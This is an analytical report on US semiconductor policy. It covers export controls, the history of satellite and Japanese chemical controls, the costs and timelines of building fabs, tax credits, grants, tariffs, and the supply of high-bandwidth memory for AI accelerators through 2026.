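Part of the explanation is that public spending has to go through Congress. Steinfeld points out that BIS can extend its export rules to new products and companies without any input from Congress, and that the law exempts it from most of the procedures that slow other agencies down. An administration can therefore reverse a chip rule within months, as it did with the H20, while a subsidy may take two years.

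There is little direct evidence in the American record that export restrictions replaced public investment, and not much that they encouraged it. The restrictions could still have made officials complacent about investing, since complacency seldom shows in public records. Private documents would be a better test, such as drafts of budget requests or staff notes on why a committee dropped a proposal.

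### Does investment matter more?

A month before she left office, Raimondo told Ward and Fitch that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls." Their article, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* (2024), also reports her view that export controls were little more than "speed bumps" for China.

Critics of the controls often quote this, but she was not proposing to drop them. Ward and Fitch note that she had stepped up enforcement, and she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology out of Beijing's hands. Her department added the controls on high-bandwidth memory three weeks before the interview appeared and issued the AI Diffusion Rule three weeks after. In December 2023, according to Fortune (2023), she had asked Congress for more money for BIS, saying its $200 million budget was about the cost of a few fighter jets. The CHIPS Act's $39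 billion for manufacturing incentives would pay for BIS at that level for 195 years, so the two policies are not competing for money.

She also had a stake in the subsidies. She had spent years getting the CHIPS Act passed and handing out its grants, and, as van Gerven (2025) points out in *US Commerce Secretary*, the incoming president had signalled that he would halt chip subsidies and rely on tariffs. She may still have been right, but as the outgoing secretary she had good reason to stress what the subsidies could do.

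Van Gerven sets her remarks beside those of Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, who called the ban on selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China "quite effective" and said Chinese chipmaking was 10 to 15 years behind the West. ASML loses sales because of the ban, which makes his praise somewhat more credible. But ASML would also benefit if governments decided that the existing ban was enough. If Fouquet is right, "speed bumps" is a poor description of at least one control.

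The usual reply to Raimondo is that export controls and domestic investment serve different purposes. Steinfeld describes controls as the defensive part of American chip strategy and the CHIPS Act as the offensive part. This is mostly right, but the two policies share one purpose, which is to widen America's lead over China in computing power. If the United States has six times China's computing power, either doubling the American total or halving the Chinese total makes the lead twelve to one. Someone who cares only about that ratio can reasonably do more of whichever is cheaper.

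For other purposes, export restrictions and investment can't replace each other. Restrictions that halved China's computing power would leave the United States just as dependent on Taiwan, and investment that doubled America's computing power would not stop the Chinese military from buying Nvidia chips. Raimondo's goal in her 2024 speech was for the United States to make about a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from zero, and investment matters more for that goal.

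Her ranking also leaves open whether controls make investment more or less worthwhile. CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), published two years before the first AI chip rules, addressed this more directly. It argued that a country has to invest in next-generation research while imposing controls, because controls "are not an end in and of themselves." On that view, the test is whether the investment happened, which an official's correct ranking of the policies doesn't guarantee.

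### Satellites on the munitions list

Before AI chips, the United States restricted sales of another technology it dominated, commercial satellites. In 1996 it moved them from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped a Chinese rocket company work out why its launches had failed. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that put satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999. Sales to allies as well as rivals then came under the State Department's arms-trade rules, known as ITAR.

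The American satellite industry's subsequent loss of market share became a standard warning about export controls. A 2007 government study, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), found that the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Other accounts give a much steeper drop. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense says the share fell from about 70% to under 30% by 2008, and The Space Review puts it at 83% before the change. The starting estimates differ by twenty percentage points, probably because they measure different things, such as all satellites or only large communications satellites.

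*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that the warning is largely wrong. The American share was returning to its old level by 2009. In 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list, it reached 69%, higher than before the law. The earlier fall coincided with the end of the dot-com boom, when the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt.

Hoffner also points out that the industry counts revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. This undermines the critics' comparison, because customers ordered most of the satellites launched in the supposedly free years of 1996–1998 before 1996, when satellites were also on the munitions list. The delay weakens Hoffner's own case less, because customers must have ordered the satellites launched in 2013 by about 2010, well before the rules changed. The controls may have held the share below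 what it would otherwise have been, but they did not prevent a recovery.

The harm to suppliers is better documented, though mostly from their own reports. BIS surveyed 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations in the space industry. Of the 995 that used the export-control system, 35% said they had lost sales between 2009 and 2012, worth between $988 million and $2 billion in total. Most of these losses were under $2 million each. Across the survey, 336 organisations had avoided exporting products under ITAR, some because they could not tell whether the rules applied. One company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier, although the customer said the magnets weren't controlled. The survey also found 128 organisations that said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

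Export controls affected research less than sales. Only 100 of the organisations reported changing their R&D spending because of the controls, and 83 had abandoned or altered a line of business. One organisation asked why it should develop products with so few customers, which is the market-size argument against chip controls. Among universities that used the export system, 28% had changed their research spending, compared with 9% of companies, probably because sharing controlled technology with a foreign student can count as an export.

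Public support came mainly through government orders. The Breaking Defense article describes the industry as an arsenal that depended almost entirely on military purchases. Hoffner's figures include commercial sales, so this is surely an exaggeration, but the government did give suppliers another customer. Its demand was unreliable, however. Hoffner reports that automatic budget cuts in 2013 reduced the Defense Department's space budget by 62%.

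Hoffner thinks these cuts help explain why Washington loosened the rules. Both times it moved satellites off the munitions list, in 1996 and in November 2014, government space spending was falling sharply and commercial launches were booming. If so, the cuts led to the looser rules, because officials had more reason to let the industry sell abroad when it was getting less public money. The dates alone can't confirm this, since they would show the same pattern if loosening the rules had caused the cuts. The 2014 change also took years. Congress asked for a study of the risks in its defence act for 2010, received the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* in April 2012, and then had to change the law. Even after 2014, American firms could not sell satellites to China.

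AI chips resemble satellites in that American firms lead the market, the product has military uses and China is the main worry. But the munitions list also burdened satellite sales to allies such as France and Canada, and European manufacturers could build satellites themselves. The AI chip rules don't restrict most allied customers, and no European or Japanese company sells an accelerator close to Nvidia's best. The foreign direct product rule would also restrict many companies that tried to sell one. Satellite makers lost foreign orders during a slump, while the AI chip market was booming when Nvidia lost its Chinese orders.

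The satellite case is a better guide to what might happen if the boom ends. Chip companies with falling orders at home would press for access to China, as satellite makers pressed for exports, and a government unwilling to support them with public money might allow the sales as the cheapest way to help them.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Previously, one licence could cover many shipments. Japan said it could no longer trust South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, but most observers saw the change as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling on forced labour during Japan's colonial rule. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* stresses that Japan never banned the exports,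 but that the threat of a ban was enough to worry Korean businesses.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8% but did not reduce its exports of photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. Dependence on Japan does not explain the difference, because in 2018 South Korea bought 88% of its imported photoresist from Japan, 32% of its hydrogen fluoride and 21% of its fluorinated polyimide. Korean buyers also turned to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan for some of the restricted chemicals.

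South Korea responded to Japan's controls with public money. According to Koo's chronology in *Securitizing high-technology industries*, the government secured a supplementary budget of 2.7 trillion won (about $2 billion) for materials, parts and equipment on 2 August 2019, less than a month after the controls took effect. It followed this with 7.1 trillion won for 2020 to 2022, about 70% of it for developing technology. This is far stronger evidence of cause than anything in the American record, because the money came quickly and went to the industries Japan had threatened, and the government openly presented it as a response.

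It is less clear whether the money achieved much. Koo complains that the programme had no clear measure of success and no end date, and that the number of supplier firms whose profits did not cover their financing costs doubled between 2019 and 2021. But the pandemic hit during that period and would have hurt weak firms anyway. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, compared listed Korean companies and found that those able to make the restricted chemicals expanded their production capacity and increased their sales, but did not increase their R&D. The subsidies were associated with higher profits, but Baek and colleagues found no evidence that they led to more research.

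By contrast, R&D among Chinese firms rose greatly after the 2007 American rule. One explanation is that Korean firms mostly needed more of a chemical that they or a Belgian supplier already knew how to make. A Chinese company cut off from an advanced chipmaking machine may have no other supplier and therefore have to learn how to build one.

Japan, which imposed the restriction, made no comparable investment at the time. Its hydrogen fluoride makers sold more to the United States and other countries, and in the 2023 version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang found no fall in output across Japan's chip-related industries. Japan began subsidising chip factories heavily only in 2021, after a worldwide shortage had stopped car production lines. The best-known grant went to a TSMC plant in Kumamoto. It would be hard to connect these subsidies to Japan's dispute with South Korea over wartime labour.

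The American and Japanese controls both relied on the strong position of domestic firms at one stage of the chip supply chain, and in both cases the target reacted by trying to make the product at home. But Japan's purpose was to put pressure on a friendly neighbour in a political dispute, and it lifted the last restriction in June 2023, once relations improved. It was not trying to hold back South Korea's chip industry, so it had no lead to use and no particular reason to invest during the four years the controls lasted. The United States, by contrast, says it wants the time its controls provide.

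## Building chip factories

A chip factory is one of the slowest things a country can build during a hardware lead. TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A company that decided to build today and took as long would start selling chips in mid-2031, about half a year after a four-year lead had run out.

### From site to first sale

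A company first looks for land with room to expand, plenty of water and electricity, and sewers that can take industrial waste. Amkor, a packaging company, moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, and delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), residents had worried that the water-treatment system could not remove the plant's chemicals. The city attributed the move to market demand and a bigger project.

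Chip factories also need permits. TSMC needed an air permit and reviews of its water, sewer and grading plans for its third Arizona fab. It asked the federal government to help speed up the approvals and broke ground in April 2025, earlier than planned, according to *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

Federal environmental review can take much longer. Congress has exempted some CHIPS-funded projects from it, but Micron still needed a review for its New York memory plant because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetland. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill of the same name, covers federal environmental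 reviews, permits for filling wetlands and court challenges to permits. Changes like these would help fabs that have yet to apply for permits, but not those already waiting for machines or customers.

Once they have permits, builders put up the shell on foundations stiff enough to keep vibration from reaching the machines. Inside, they fit out the clean room, where filters remove nearly all the dust and pipes bring in gases and very pure water. TSMC said in 2024 that each of its first three Arizona fabs would have about twice the clean-room area of a standard logic fab.

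Engineers then install the machines, and TSMC's first Arizona fab fell behind at this stage. In July 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install them, though the fab was only slightly late in the end.

Next the company makes trial wafers and adjusts the process until enough of the chips work. Customers test samples before they place large orders, because the same design can behave slightly differently on another production line. A finished building may therefore earn nothing for a year or more. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by July 2026 but doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

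A TSMC fab in Taiwan typically takes about two years from groundbreaking to production, compared with nearly five for the company's first fab in Arizona, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The Arizona figure seems to count from the announcement in 2020. Counted from the start of construction in 2021, it is closer to three and a half years. TSMC hopes to build its third Arizona fab about as fast as it builds in Taiwan. If it does, its later American fabs could open well within a four-year lead.

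### What a fab costs

TSMC's first three Arizona fabs were a $65 billion project, or about $22 billion each. The machines cost about the same in Taiwan, but TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors in January 2023 that constructing the buildings could cost four to five times as much in the United States.

Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $15 billion, of which $2 billion is for the building and $13 billion for machines. If the building costs four times as much in Arizona, the same fab costs $21 billion there. A 25% tax credit brings this down to $15.75 billion, still a little more than in Taiwan, while a 35% credit brings it down to $13.65 billion. These figures are invented and leave out running costs and any Taiwanese subsidy, but they suggest that a credit of this size can close most of the gap in upfront cost. The credit does not make up for delay. At a cost of capital of 8% a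 year, a finished $20 billion plant that stands idle for a year costs the company $1.6 billion.

### The investment credit

A company builds a $20 billion plant if it expects profits worth more than $20 billion in today's money. A 25% tax credit repays $5 billion, so the company needs profits of only $15 billion. A 35% credit repays $7 billion and lowers the threshold to $13 billion. A plant with expected profits of $14 billion is therefore built with a 35% credit but not with a 25% credit. A plant with expected profits of $25 billion would be built without any credit, so at the 35% rate the Treasury spends $7 billion on it without getting an extra plant.

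The credit's rate depends on when the plant enters service, and eligibility depends on when construction starts, as Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion* explains. The table assumes that the whole cost qualifies.

| Construction starts | Plant enters service | Credit on $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2025 | $5 billion |
| 2023 | 2027 | $7 billion |
| 31 December 2026 | 2030 | $7 billion |
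| 1 January 2027, law unchanged | 2030 | nothing |

The company in the second row committed to building its plant when the credit was 25%, and Congress later gave it another $2 billion for that plant. TSMC's second Arizona fab seems to be in this position. The extra money may have helped such companies finish the plant or start another, but it can't have caused the original decision.

In the last two rows, a one-day difference in when construction starts is worth $7 billion, so a company with a site ready has a strong reason to start in December. The deadline can lead a company to start a project earlier without leading to any additional projects. The plant may still open late, because the deadline applies to the start of construction, not to production.

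The credit is refundable, meaning a company with no tax bill still receives the money. But it arrives only once the plant is in service, so the company has to finance construction itself. Officials also can't direct it to the chips the country most lacks.

### Grants

Grants let officials choose which projects to fund. In her 2024 CSIS speech, Raimondo said her department would favour plants that could operate by 2030, which excluded some good proposals with later dates. Makers of the most advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion, and she planned to give them about $28 billion. She told chief executives they would be lucky to get half of what they wanted, and many got less than that.

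Hard bargaining lets the government fund more with the same money, but it takes time. The Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the CHIPS Act became law. By January 2025 it had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. It pays companies as they reach agreed milestones, the last of which is due in 2033. In June 2026, another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but still no final award.

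Companies that expect a grant may wait for it before building a plant they would otherwise have started. TSMC gave uncertainty over its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab, and GlobalFoundries reportedly held back plans to build a fab in New York until Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

Conservative critics object to the government choosing which projects to subsidise. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* quotes the argument that officials cannot tell which projects deserve money without prices and profits. A Joint Economic Committee paper warns of lobbying, favouritism and subsidy wars between countries. York, of the Tax Foundation, would rather let every industry deduct the full cost of investment immediately. That avoids favouritism, but it would do little to move a fab from Taiwan to Arizona if investors there lack a reason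 to prefer chips over other investments.

President Trump wanted better terms from the companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that an award of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more, not by giving money back. Samsung's $4.7 billion award is 12.8% of the $37 billion it plans to invest in Texas, so it would have to promise nearly $120 billion to reach 4% the same way. Such a target encourages companies to announce large investments, whether or not they build any faster.

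### Shares in Intel

In August 2025 the government converted Intel's awards into a 9.9% stake in the company, agreeing to pay $8.9 billion for the shares. Intel had been due to receive much of this money as it reached construction milestones. The Congressional Research Service reports that under the new deal Intel no longer has to meet those milestones for its commercial fabs. Intel, which was short of cash, got the money sooner, but the government lost its main way of making sure that Intel spent it on building fabs.

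The deal makes it harder for Intel to leave manufacturing. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. This does more to protect Intel's existing factories than to encourage new ones.

The government restricts some of Intel's sales to China, but as a shareholder it now also gains when those sales rise. This gives officials a new reason to be lenient, though no evidence shows that the stake has influenced a licence.

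### Tariffs

Trump told Congress in March 2025 to scrap the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to get companies to build. A tariff raises the price of imported chips, so an American plant can charge more at home. Suppose a plant sells $6 billion of chips a year, half of them to American buyers. A 25% tariff could let it earn up to $750 million more a year, or $7.5 billion over ten years. That is roughly what the credit pays on a $20 billion plant.

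But a company deciding now would gain nothing from the tariff until its plant opened, and by then another president might have dropped it. Liebman and Reynolds found that capital spending was lower under temporary tariffs, which is also discouraging. A tariff doesn't help the plant sell the half of its chips that go abroad, and unless it covers finished servers, buyers can avoid it by importing servers with the chips already inside.

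American data centres would pay much of the higher price caused by a tariff wide enough to bring in fabs, so the tariff could reduce the computing power that the fabs are supposed to supply. The January 2026 duty covers so few chips that it avoids most of this harm, but it also gives few companies a reason to build. The threat of a wider duty may give companies a stronger incentive. Park describes Washington as using chip tariffs to press foreign companies to produce in the United States.

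Either tariffs or credits could make the same $20 billion plant profitable, so Pat Gelsinger goes too far in claiming that they cannot replace each other. But they differ in when the money comes, who pays it and how likely it is to last, and on all three counts the credit is more useful to a company that has to raise billions before it sells a chip. Gelsinger's argument for a longer credit rather than a higher one is stronger. He wants Congress to keep the credit until 2032, because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years.

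### Purchase commitments

A customer that promises to buy chips reduces the risk that a plant will sit idle. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract, which Elon Musk said was for Tesla chips to be made at Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. Such a contract may help a plant more than a grant the size of Samsung's, because it also makes borrowing easier.

A lack of customers can hold back a new chip factory. Intel delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand, and warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it didn't find more customers. It later agreed to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems. Intel was still building in Ohio in June 2026.

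Commitments tend to go to the manufacturer that is already best, and often don't require it to make the chips in a particular place. Nvidia's commitments, for example, mostly support Asian factories. A government that wants American plants would also have to pay for the location, for instance by offering buyers a bonus for chips from American fabs.

### Should Congress extend the credit?

By late November 2026 the Cornyn-Kelly bill to extend the credit by five years was with the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders support the idea.

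The industry mostly points to foreign competition. In Jennifer Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*, SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, says South Korea offers 20% to 30% of qualifying investment costs, or $4 billion to $6 billion on a $20 billion plant. An American credit of $7 billion is worth more, but if the credit has expired, a company that has not yet broken ground has a clear reason to consider South Korea.

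Gelsinger's example is flat-panel displays. China made almost none in 2004, and by 2024, after heavy public funding, its companies had 72% of the market for liquid-crystal displays. Samsung and LG gave up that market. This is decent evidence that subsidies can move an industry, but weaker evidence that a tax credit lasting a few years can, because China's support lasted two decades.

Some supporters want Congress to extend the tax credit and expand it to cover chip design, as the SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) proposes. The credit would then go not only to companies choosing whether to build fabs in Arizona or Taiwan, but also to companies such as Nvidia, which already design their chips in the United States and return billions to shareholders. A design credit might still bring more research, but it would not fund fab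 construction.

Data centres do not receive the credit directly, though Michel's objection, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, was that it subsidises them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to extend the credit to data centres. They benefit only if the credit makes chips cheaper, which is unlikely during a shortage, when prices depend on how much buyers will pay. Once there is enough capacity, competing chipmakers would pass more of the credit on to buyers, and Michel would be closer to right.

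The better objection is that the AI boom is already paying for fabs. If AI companies will buy every chip TSMC can make, most new plants look like the one with $25 billion of expected profits. But a fab started in 2028 will take several years to open, and demand could fall in that time. A fixed-rate credit pays too much in a boom and perhaps too little in a slump. Congress could lower the rate when chip profits are high, but that would make it harder for companies to plan.

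### Announcements and chips

According to Park, companies had announced more than 160 chip projects worth over $825 billion in 30 states between the passage of the CHIPS Act and late November 2026. Actual spending is much lower. SEMI puts American investment in fabs and advanced packaging at $24 billion in 2025 and thinks it could reach $81 billion a year by 2030.

If spending rose in a straight line between those two figures, companies would spend $315 billion from 2025 to 2030, less than 40% of the $825 billion they have announced. The comparison is rough because the announcements also include suppliers' plants and money spent before 2025. Still, companies probably plan to spend much of the $825 billion in the 2030s, and they could cancel those plans.

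TSMC's own total for US investment is uncertain. It began at $12 billion in 2020 and reached $265 billion in July 2026. On 4 December its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, which would bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026). But the company's formal statements that day still gave $265 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026), and Focal News reports that TSMC confirmed the lower figure (*TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). Until TSMC says what the extra $100 billion would build, $265 billion is the safer figure. Even the plan for that amount is not firm, with descriptions ranging from six to more than ten logic fabs (EconoTimes, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026).

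Capacity forecasts are somewhat more useful than dollar figures. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) cites a forecast that the United States will have 28% of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. Raimondo's target of about a fifth by 2030 was for the most advanced chips, a narrower class, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both also depend on plants that are not yet running.

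### TSMC, Intel and Samsung at the end of 2026

TSMC is much the furthest along of the companies making chips for others.

| TSMC Arizona | Generation | Earlier production date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre | 2024, then 2025 | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre | 2026, then 2028 | building finished, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
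| Third fab | 2-nanometre | by 2030 | under construction since April 2025 |
| Fourth fab | 2-nanometre | none given | early work begun |
| Fifth fab | more advanced | none given | ground broken on 4 December 2026 |

The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC has brought the second fab forward from 2028, but it will still open a year later than the company first planned. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that the first fab's share of working chips is comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. This answers one old doubt about American manufacturing, that its workers and suppliers could not match Taiwan's quality, but it is weaker evidence about cost.

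Packaging is further behind. TSMC broke ground on an advanced packaging plant in Phoenix in 2026 and wants to offer its main packaging methods there before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Amkor's plant in Peoria is due in 2028. Until one of these plants opens, processors made at TSMC's Arizona fab will usually have to go to Asia to be packaged into accelerators. Making processors in Arizona therefore doesn't yet give the United States its own supply of accelerators, and a blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of both.

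Intel began making its own most advanced processors at a new fab in Chandler, Arizona, in 2025. Its much larger site in Ohio will open four years late because Intel lacks outside customers.

Samsung has made chips in Austin, Texas, since 1996. In November 2021 it announced its Taylor fab, with production planned for 2024, but later delayed production to 2025 and then to 2026. Some trade reports blamed the delays on slow CHIPS payments, and Samsung did press the government to pay faster. As of July 2026 it had not announced any increase in its $37 billion plan. *Texas’ microchip industry investment luring high-profile firms* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the state has put more than $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023, so state as well as federal policy may help explain why a company builds a fab in Texas.

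### What brought the investment?

Politicians are unreliable sources on why companies build chip factories. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) credits Trump with TSMC's expansion, while Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026) credits the CHIPS Act with the fabs in Texas. The Commerce Department cited TSMC's third fab as an example of progress under an office Trump created in March 2025, but TSMC had announced that fab in April 2024.

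Subsidies probably affected the first wave of factory plans. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the subsidies. That year's worldwide chip shortage could explain some of the hiring. But companies also delayed construction while they waited for awards, which they would have had little reason to do if the money made no difference.

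AI demand explains the later expansion better than subsidies do. TSMC and Intel both won large CHIPS awards and could claim the same tax credit. TSMC brought its second fab forward, which an executive attributed to "AI-related demand from our customers", while Intel delayed its Ohio project for lack of demand. Subsidies available to both companies can't explain why one sped up and the other slowed down. TSMC also raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $265 billion without a matching increase in its grant. However, the tax credit does grow with investment, and TSMC started its fifth fab 27 days before the credit's deadline, so the credit may well have influenced the start date.

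The effect of tariffs is harder to separate from that of AI demand, because political pressure and AI demand both encouraged TSMC to invest more in the United States. TSMC's $100 billion increase in March 2025 came while Trump was threatening chip tariffs and renegotiating awards, and later increases came alongside Taiwan's investment pledge to Washington. Comparing TSMC's expansion in the United States with its expansion in countries that made no such threats would help. If both grew at the same rate, tariffs added little.

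Fears about Taiwan's security probably affect where TSMC builds more than how much it builds. AI demand alone would favour Taiwan, where TSMC can build faster and more cheaply, but the company plans to put about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona. Subsidies and tariffs could also explain that choice, so the best evidence that fear plays a part would be American customers paying more for chips made in Arizona than for identical ones from Taiwan.

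Very little evidence links decisions about American chip factories to the export restrictions. The Congressional Research Service lists the reasons that more than one company gave for changing its schedule: federal money, workers, customers and environmental review. Those reasons explain delays better than the original decisions to build, but several of those decisions came too early to be a response to the restrictions. TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries had all announced American fabs before the October 2022 rules. House members also introduced a bill in November 2025 to extend the credit through 2031 (SEMI, 2025), a year before the latest restriction, the rule on remote access.

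The best candidate for a restriction that brought investment home is an earlier one, on Huawei. TSMC announced its Arizona plant on 15 May 2020, the same day that the Commerce Department moved to stop foreign fabs from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC may have hoped that an American fab would win it goodwill in Washington, and perhaps even some licences. If so, the restriction helped to bring in the investment by giving Washington something to bargain with. But companies and governments negotiate such plants for months, and tariffs or subsidies could have given TSMC the same hope. Settling the question would require records of what American officials offered TSMC that spring.

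## Securing memory supply

The processors from TSMC's Arizona fabs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in late 2026 the memory may be harder to buy than the processors. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total spending should grow by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, they would have $53 left for processors, buildings, power and everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150 but have only $48 left.

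### From memory chip to stack

An accelerator that generates text has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again for each new word. Suppose a model fills 120 gigabytes. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, moves about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a Hungarian hardware site's report. Eight stacks together could deliver the whole model in an eightieth of a second. An ordinary memory module moving 50 gigabytes a second would need 2.4 seconds. (Operators can answer many users with each reading, which makes slow memory less of a handicap than this suggests.)

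High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because each stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary module. To build a stack, the manufacturer starts with DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones. It etches thousands of narrow holes through each chip and fills them with copper to carry signals between layers. It then grinds the wafers thin, stacks eight or more chips on a base chip and bonds them with heat.

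A wafer supplies fewer bits when it is made into HBM than when it is made into ordinary memory, partly because HBM's vertical connections take up room. Suppose a wafer holds either 1,000 ordinary memory chips, of which 900 work, or 750 HBM chips of the same capacity. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's yield is around 70%. At that yield, about 525 of the 750 HBM chips would work, giving 58% as many bits as the 900 ordinary chips.

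Taller stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) waste more wafer capacity, because one faulty layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of working, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 61% of sixteen-layer ones. Micron told investors in June 2026 that HBM was "soaking up more wafers" and that adding wafer capacity now requires new sites.

### Three suppliers in a shortage

SK Hynix had 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Popa. SK Hynix's share had been 58% a quarter earlier. Kwon (2026) reports in *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* that the investment bank Bernstein estimates Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from Korean export statistics, so it is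 less certain than company accounts would be.

SK Hynix lost ground partly because customers were slow to approve its HBM4, the newest generation. While it waited, it moved some capacity to ordinary memory and lost little by doing so. The two Korean companies' DRAM revenue was $128 billion in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Park (2026), *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Up 24.5%*. Based on Bernstein's estimates, HBM brought in only about an eighth of that. Buyers of HBM therefore compete for wafers with buyers of server and phone memory.

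World DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier. SK Hynix earned an operating margin of 80%, as Hsiao (2026) writes in *SK Hynix's record quarter*.

DRAM prices should rise more slowly in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for ordinary DRAM that compound to a rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

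TrendForce expects total DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, but industry sources in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if the second is about smaller buyers. The makers are promising more of their output to large customers under long contracts, so companies that buy what remains would feel the shortage first.

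Micron expects the memory shortage to last beyond 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive expects tight supply through 2030, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Indiana Packaging Plant, Eyes HBM4E by 3Q29* (2026). Both companies are selling long-term contracts, which customers are more likely to sign if they expect years of scarcity. Counterpoint, which sells no memory, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

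### How many accelerators the memory can supply

Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix sold a combined $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator carries eight 36-gigabyte stacks, each holding 288 gigabits.

| | At $3 a gigabit | At $5.50 a gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| One 36-gigabyte stack | $864 | $1,584 |
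| Eight stacks | $6,912 | $12,672 |
| Accelerators supplied by $16.3 billion of HBM | 2.36 million | 1.29 million |

Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2026 equals about 2.3 million chips a quarter if every chip is a B300, which has as much memory as Rubin and counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. Nvidia could hardly have built that many with the lower estimate of memory supply. The higher estimate is probably closer, since much of what the companies sold was older HBM that may have cost less than $3 a gigabit. Micron's share raises the total by about a fifth, to 2.9 million accelerators a quarter for Nvidia, Google, AMD and everyone else.

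The industry can finish only as many accelerators as the scarcer part allows:

accelerators = the smaller of (processors made) and (total HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator)

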